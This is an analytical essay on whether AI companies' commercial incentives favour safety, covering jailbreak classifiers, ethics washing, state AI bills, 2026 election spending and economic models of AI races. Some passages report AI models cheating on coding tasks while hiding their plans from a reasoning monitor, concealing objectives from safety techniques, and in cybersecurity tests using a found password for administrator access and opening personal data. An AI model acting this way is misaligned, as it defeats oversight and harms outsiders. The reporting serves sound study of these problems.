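A filter that blocks questions about poisons will sometimes block a chemistry teacher, and running it takes computing power for every customer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured both effects in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They had built filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out, to stop people from tricking it into helping with things like chemical weapons. In an automated test, the filters cut the share of such tricks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. However, the model also refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and cost 23.7% more to run.

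A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had made the classifiers much more efficient. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that runs a light first check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more computing power. The system needed a fortieth of the computing power of a simpler design they tried and refused only 0.05% of real requests.

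Commercial pressure probably helped here. Anthropic had strong reasons to stop annoying customers and wasting computing power, and a company is more likely to keep a cheap safeguard when a rival cuts its prices. But while customers push a company to make its filters cheaper and less intrusive, hardly any push it to catch more poisoners. A chemistry teacher who can't get an answer will complain or cancel, while people who weren't poisoned because a filter worked don't know that it protected them.

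### Will ordinary business reasons solve the hard problems?

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked in 2026 whether the ordinary business reasons to fix misbehaving models will also lead to solutions to the hard alignment problems. These involve models whose work people can't easily check and which may behave well only when they seem to be observed. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the summer of 2022 that they knew of no solution that would keep working as models became more capable. 商傳媒 reports that this is still the case.

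There is a decent argument that commercial incentives will come to favour safety. As agents take on longer jobs, customers can check less of the work, so trustworthiness becomes a larger part of what they are buying. A firm that hands over a month of programming wants to know that the agent won't cheat in week three. Self-interest gives the developer even more reason to want this, because it depends on its own models more than any customer does. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company warned investors that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work and introduce flaws into future models.

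Small failures may also come before large ones. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond their assigned tasks. Such incidents are embarrassing and bad for sales, so companies have reason to learn from them. The lessons may even carry over to new situations. InstructGPT got better at following instructions about code, and sometimes in languages other than English, although its training contained very little of either.

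The main argument on the other side is that customers complain about what they can see, and a company can remove that without removing the cause. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. This worked well as long as they only monitored the reasoning. When they began to penalise the flagged reasoning during training, the model learned to leave its plans out of the text, so the problem would have looked nearly fixed to anyone reading it, but the model still cheated at a significant rate.

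Training from human feedback has a similar weakness, because it rewards answers that people approve of. If a rater can't spot a mistake, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a right one, and this gets worse as models take on work that fewer people understand. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. Pachocki has warned that models are rapidly becoming harder to monitor, according to the newsletter post *AI 185: Preference Cascade*. Adam Kalai, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compares current alignment practice to reinforcing a structurally unsound dome.

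A company may also find it cheaper to contain a model than to align it. If an isolated environment and a monitor keep an agent's failures at a level buyers accept, the company has less commercial reason to find out why the agent misbehaves. Relying on containment could be sensible for today's agents but still leave the company with no other safeguard when a later model gets past the monitor.

The answer to Calvin's question therefore depends largely on whether dangerous failures first appear in a mild form that somebody notices, and on whether companies then fix the cause. Business incentives look strong when both are true, as with agents that break into the wrong computer. They look weak for a model that hides what it is doing, because its customers are satisfied and its developer has no complaints to investigate. Researchers can build tests for concealment, but testing can only delay a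 product that is already selling well, and a manager under pressure to launch will be tempted to skip it.

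## Can ethics and safety work serve companies without making AI safer?

A company that skips a test for concealment can still publish ethical principles, sponsor academic conferences and employ safety researchers who believe in what they do. Some critics think companies support ethics and safety work because most of it doesn't threaten their profits and some of it makes them look good. Critics first said this about AI ethics, and later about the industry's warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe.

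### Ethics washing

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) described technology policymakers who agreed that something must be done but not on what. Ethics appealed to them as an easy option, and he called it the new "industry self-regulation". An injured person can sue a company for breaking a law, but usually no one outside the company can hold it to its own principles.

His example was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the data sharing.

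Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics programme seriously. The people running it should involve everyone affected early and regularly, accept independent outside oversight, and explain the reasons for each decision. They should also justify their choice of values, never use ethics as a substitute for human rights, and state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. Google's handling of Timnit Gebru's paper fails the condition about explaining decisions, because she couldn't find out who had objected. An outsider can check most of these conditions without guessing at anyone's motives, though a company could meet all six and still build something harmful.

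He was just as critical of the European Commission, which was drafting voluntary ethics guidelines based on rights that Europeans already had in law. The EU later adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024, so voluntary ethics did not prevent regulation there, although it may have delayed it.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made this charge in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies accept voluntary principles and rules requiring technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, but oppose severe restrictions. Research on "ethical AI" helps them, he argued, by treating a controversial product as one that needs adjusting. For example, while San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law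 that would let companies keep selling their systems to the police if the systems passed required tests for bias.

Ochigame's best evidence comes from a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The Partnership on AI, founded by five large technology companies, drafted minimum requirements for using such algorithms responsibly. Ochigame and three colleagues thought courts shouldn't use them at all, because the algorithms learn from arrest records, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. The Partnership responded by adding that many experts thought nobody should be detained on an algorithm's score alone, without a hearing. Ochigame considered this an easy concession, since none of the major companies in the Partnership sold these algorithms.

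Ochigame had volunteered for a prison abolition group and wasn't neutral about jails. But Joichi Ito, who ran the Media Lab and had good reason to defend its partners, privately told a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". The lab stayed in the Partnership despite this concern.

Ochigame's claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the whole field goes too far. Ochigame reports that Microsoft managers encouraged the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork to study fairness in algorithms because the company wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft's commercial motive doesn't make her mathematics wrong, and a regulator can use that mathematics to check Microsoft. Company money probably influences which questions researchers ask more than whether their answers are correct. Few companies will pay for a study of whether they should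 abandon a product.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that companies use the word "ethics" to support deregulation, but thought some critics had wrongly begun to treat ethics itself as trivial, as if moral philosophy were no more than corporate ethics boards and public relations. This is self-defeating, because anyone who calls a company's ethics board a sham is making a moral judgement and needs reasons for it. Ochigame's objection to using algorithms to decide whom to jail, for example, is itself an ethical argument, and the companies' partners found it inconvenient.

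### Are warnings of catastrophe advertising?

Critics say that a company's warnings of catastrophe can also advertise its product. A company that says its model might soon outwit humanity is also saying that the model is extremely clever, and newspapers will report this for free. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts but finds them frightening. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who had resigned from Google's ethics team, made a similar argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. The decision got far more attention than an ordinary release would have, and OpenAI published the full model nine months later.

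The blogger Scott Alexander replied to this and two related charges in October 2026, after AI companies' warnings had become more dire. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plot would be very stupid. Alexander isn't neutral, since he has long written in support of AI safety and co-wrote a forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the experts he cites.

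Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He reports that most of them worked at universities and had no ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

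These figures show that serious worry is common among AI researchers. They don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff, because Alexander gives no separate figures for the two groups. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond, and only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted for the 2023 survey took part. The share who gave extinction or something equally bad at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Someone who answers "10%" also thinks such a disaster probably won't happen. Still, these answers are hard to explain as advertising, because most of the researchers had no AI model to sell, even if some university departments depend on industry money.

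Alexander also points to people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Alexander writes that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but that was true only after he left Google. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If warning about AI's dangers helped companies sell it, LeCun would have a reason to do so.

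As for the leaders, Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about the dangers of superintelligence, in which Dario Amodei took part before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

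This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude, but a sincere belief can also help sell a product. A better test is whether companies emphasise danger when they most want money. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mostly presented alignment to investors as an ordinary technical matter, which doesn't fit well with the idea that fear raises the share price. The charge is more plausible for claims about a particular new model. If a company says its model is dangerously good at hacking, a customer could take that as a recommendation. In such cases the company should let outsiders repeat its tests of the model, so that nobody has to trust its motives.

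### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on the paper Google had tried to suppress replied that the letter's talk of imagined future minds drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. On this view, warnings about the future are convenient for companies because there are no present victims who might sue, whereas warnings about bias usually identify specific victims and a product.

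Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

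*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes mocked the catastrophe stories as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she is unlikely to have been trying to vindicate them. In a University of Zurich press release, she concluded only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments didn't measure newspaper space, research grants or legislators' time, which are limited in a way that concern in a survey is not. They also relied on a few headlines, which are a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

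A different study suggests why a company might still prefer to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Their message tests with 1,063 people supported focusing on closer harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. If they are right, a company that wanted a passive public would rather discuss extinction than layoffs. But this strategy would be risky. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen evidently thought the two fears added up. He told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems said to "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

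### Do the warnings win rules that shut out rivals?

Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the three charges. If AI is too dangerous for most people to build, perhaps the government should let only a few big companies build it. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI regulation had attracted both "Baptists", who sincerely wanted to prevent harm, and "bootleggers", who would profit from restrictions on everyone else, as smugglers had profited from America's ban on alcohol. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

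Andreessen's argument is harder to answer than the charge of hype because it works even if every Baptist is sincere, so Amodei's opinions in 2013 don't refute it. The economics are also plausible. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, OpenAI would spend 0.04% of its sales of about $50 billion, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. Ochigame noted in 2019 that large companies might prefer mild regulation to none, because they can more easily pay for specialists to comply with it.

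The best evidence for the theory is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models. The following year, OpenAI had a chance to support an actual bill in California's legislature, SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. It exempted small developers.

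OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that safety rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the company got many of them, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

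In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they wouldn't cover the start-up in the example above. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

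New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Anthropic took no formal position at the time, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the fines could hurt smaller companies. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it and asked for a national standard.

OpenAI's record fits ethics washing better than capture, since it asked for regulation in general but resisted the strictest bill it was offered. Capture fits Anthropic better, but the likely victims are other large companies, not start-ups. Anthropic already had a safety framework, so a law requiring one would cost it little and might cost a less careful competitor more. That gives Anthropic a selfish reason to support SB 53. But a company that wants to be careful, and would fall behind its competitors if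 it were careful alone, should also support such a law, and supporters of a counterweight want laws like this for the same reason. A bill that banned small developers, or required something only Anthropic could do, would be better evidence of capture.

### What the industry spent on the 2026 midterms

Paying for elections costs companies much more than changing their public position on a bill. In 2026, two networks of political groups with money from the AI industry took opposite sides. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future wanted light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards.

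Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to the *Leading the Future* page of the writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker. Brockman and Amodei's old disagreement about racing had turned into a fight over legislation. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's main political committee and that several Anthropic employees gave six-figure sums.

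Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind that network, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending its money on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other money on candidates. But in June the group said it had raised $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of the other donors are unknown because the group doesn't have to name them.

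The two sides spent comparable amounts on candidates, though the totals depend on the tracker. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million from Leading the Future's network, while Gage, using Transformer's figures from three days after the election, put the spending of Leading the Future's side at $27.9 million. Transformer lists two committees for Public First, with $18.5 million from the one that mostly supports Democrats (*Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and $7.9 million from its Republican counterpart (*Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026), or about $26.4 million together.

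Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. An early attack ad, quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2026), said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

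The AI industry's richest backers spent millions to punish a politician for acting on warnings about AI, which they would hardly have done if those warnings were publicity for the whole industry. But the fight could still have a narrower commercial motive. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Campaign Legal Center objects to both sides' money because a small group with a financial stake in AI is drowning out everyone else, whichever rules that group wants. A voter could agree with Public First about safeguards and still dislike an AI company paying to promote them.

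Neither network got much for its money in November. After the primaries, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive races Gage lists, including a South Carolina Senate race on which it spent $4.8 million. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the election, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than which AI network paid for the ads.

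## What does economic theory predict about profit and safety?

Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance each year of a serious accident that would cost the company $200 million and people outside it $2 billion. The company could cut that chance to 4% by spending $30 million a year.

The safety work would remove six percentage points of risk, which would save the company $12 million a year on average (6% of $200 million). The work costs $30 million, so the company won't pay for it. But it would save everyone together $132 million (6% of $2.2 billion), more than four times its cost.

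If the law makes the company bear a quarter of outsiders' losses, an accident would cost it $700 million. The work then saves it $42 million, so it invests. But if the work also delays a launch at a cost of $20 million, the total cost rises to $50 million and the company declines again.

In symbols, the company invests when

Δp × (L + sH) > C + D

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of an accident, L is the company's own loss and H is the loss to outsiders. The company bears a share s of H. The safety work costs it C, and the delay costs it D.

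H can be far more than any company could pay. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. By the reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans.

Economists have modelled most parts of this inequality. Their models of ordinary errors mainly cover who loses money when a product fails, while their models of races cover what a company loses by delaying, which depends on what its rivals do.

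### Everyday errors

Imagine that a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, but the company that supplied the underlying model may lose nothing directly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market like this, in which one provider sells access to several competing firms. AI makes the firms' work cheaper but causes accidents, and only the firms pay for those. Both the provider and the firms can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is

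c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is how expensive accidents are. The firm collects k pieces of safety data and the provider collects n. The exponent β is how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows, and ρ is below 1 because the provider's general-purpose data suits each firm's needs imperfectly.

Each firm adds data until any further addition would cost more than it saves. A firm with lower costs can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. How much more depends on the market. If β is 1 and the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give about 15% more effective safety data with two firms and about 53% more with five.

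This supports the product-quality view, since it means competition can push companies towards safety. But more competition also shrinks each firm's profits, which reduces the amount the firm stands to save by avoiding accidents, so more competition isn't necessarily better.

The provider has weaker incentives. Its safety data helps every firm that uses the model, but it must bargain with each of them over the price, so it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and has customers who still add their own data. It then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. The firms would gain by paying it to collect more, but the bargaining doesn't lead them to do so. Frontier companies are the providers here, so they are the ones that underinvest in safety data.

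Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophes out of the model, and assumes that extra safety data never makes the product less useful and that the firms using the AI bear the cost of its accidents. These assumptions are reasonable when a travel agency's chatbot embarrasses the agency, but they fit badly when a bank's model wrongly rejects a good borrower who never finds out why.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

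A legal minimum would seem an obvious remedy for underinvestment. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that it can do harm if it applies to the wrong company. In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it, perhaps for medical screening, and raises its safety to β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share:

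Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The developer receives a share δ of the revenue, and each unit of safety brings in revenue r. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by a coefficient (c₀ or c₁), so each further improvement costs more than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each company adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

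Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current level of 0.5. The developer then does no safety work and leaves the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist still makes a small profit (0.04), so it stays in business, and the developer's profit rises to 0.2. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

A stricter rule that covers both companies works much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. An informal agreement wouldn't have achieved this, because the specialist would have earned more by cutting back on safety once the developer had met its level. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is why some companies ask for regulation, a more benign explanation than regulatory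 capture.

Tsoy found that regulation didn't backfire in a model with competition between the firms and bargaining over fees, so the effect may depend on how economists model the market. California's SB 53 also puts its main duties on the developers of the largest AI models, whereas the backfiring result comes from regulating only downstream companies. A bigger limitation is that customers in the economic model behind that result pay for every unit of safety, so it can't show what happens to safety that nobody buys.

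### Racing for a prize

Safety work costs money in both of these models, but it doesn't let a rival get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of a race in which safety work does let a rival get ahead. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

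A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes "enmity", e, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. It runs from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, which is worth se/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. But the team might have won anyway, and would then face a greater risk of disaster. With n equally matched teams, this costs 1/n per unit. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

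s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five.

If the two bitter rivals know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the stronger team takes fewer safety precautions when the other is close behind.

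Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race riskier. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

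An example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race could be rational. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a company $100 billion whether or not it had joined. If it stays out, its rivals race anyway with a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose $20 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, but its chance of winning is worth $12.5 billion, so it expects to lose only $9.5 billion.

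*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that companies will race however large the shared catastrophe is. But in the invented example, joining the race raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, so the company would stay out if a catastrophe would cost it more than $625 billion. The paper's conclusion would hold if joining added nothing to the risk, because the company would face the same loss either way. A very large company whose own decisions affect the risk therefore has some selfish reason for restraint.

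Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a possible drawback to the popular idea of slowing the race by limiting companies' computing power. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are only a few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed.

### How much faster do rivals go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the race between AI companies. In its model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Safety research takes time, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe caused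 by any of the companies would wipe out all three companies' potential gains.

In Gan's main scenario, the three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

To see why, let V be the amount of risk that one more month of delay would remove. Under the common rule, the companies slow down until

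V = r

where r is the monthly cost of waiting for their payoff, which Gan sets at 0.25%. When N companies race, each slows down only until

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A racing company counts only its own share of the risk it creates. With three companies, a month's delay therefore has to remove three times as much risk to seem worthwhile, so r becomes Nr. The rest of the formula reflects the contest for the prize, where π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. With Gan's numbers, the total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing company therefore refuses many delays that all three would prefer to accept together.

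Gan then removes the two causes separately:

| Situation | Risk a month's delay must remove | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the risk it creates | 2.75% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They act separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

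Removing the contest before the companies count all the risk they create closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it afterward closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that counts all of it. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

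The 69 months is a result of the model, and it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, that the prize is half of what they stand to gain, and that computing power doubles every six months. He then chose κ to make the companies race at the assumed speed.

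If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the shared risk becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes companies race at the assumed speed. In surveys that Gan cites, the typical AI researcher estimated the chance at 5% to 10%, though those researchers weren't asked about a full-speed race. Someone who thinks the danger is that low has little reason to trust the exact split between the two causes.

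In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve by binding all three. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that rivals should slow down when one company convincingly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up.

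If all three companies raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because they also race faster. For the same reason, the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, wouldn't slow the race in this model.

Gan finds one other way to end the race. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Companies would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, and foreign rivals could read the research too.

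### Would either company stop first?

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and works out when two rivals would stop.

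Each firm in their model improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. Its profit, π, rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps going, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at a rate λ, which never falls as the technology advances. After both firms stop, they keep earning money from what they have built and face no further risk. If its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as

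the proportional rise in its profit from going further > λ

For example, a company would continue development if another month raised its future profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of disaster. It would stop when the risk reached 4%.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops advancing, both eventually stop. They advance at least as far as a monopolist would, and usually further, because part of the profit from advancing comes at the rival's expense. But beyond some point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and do the same, so neither goes any further.

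This breaks down when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection takes too long, both firms may race forever, which would make disaster certain. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would still prefer that the other stop first.

Trust between firms also matters. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop racing. If trust is low, even two sensible firms race until there is a disaster. If trust is moderate, they might stop at once or never, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, they are very unlikely to race forever.

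Information helps in *Racing to Ruin*, but it makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Teams in that model learn how capable their rivals are and choose a safety level only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped and can respond by stopping too. This suggests that companies should let outsiders verify their pauses but be more careful about revealing exactly how close they are to a breakthrough.

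The model has only two firms, which can't restart after stopping and which agree on how dangerous the technology is. That agreement may be the hardest condition to meet. Jensen Huang and Amodei disagree about the danger, and a company that thinks the risk is small will see no reason to stop when a worried rival does.

### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them up as rival companies. The main analysis includes 338 of them. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, such as 2.4 instead of 1 against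 a safe rival.

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points but, unlike the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. Choosing it in fewer rounds reduced that chance proportionally.

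The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict unsafe play. Instead, people chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their taste for risk made no clear difference. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

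In exploratory analyses, a player whose rival had just chosen unsafe development was more likely to do the same. The odds were about 2.3 times as high in one analysis that adjusted for who was ahead and how the player had started. This was the strongest exploratory result, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance.

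The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

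The experiment also tested competition without the externality of harm to outsiders, since only the winner could suffer a setback. People taking part online for small payments may not behave like executives. If executives do behave like the participants, increasing an already heavy penalty might achieve less than showing a company that its rivals are being careful.

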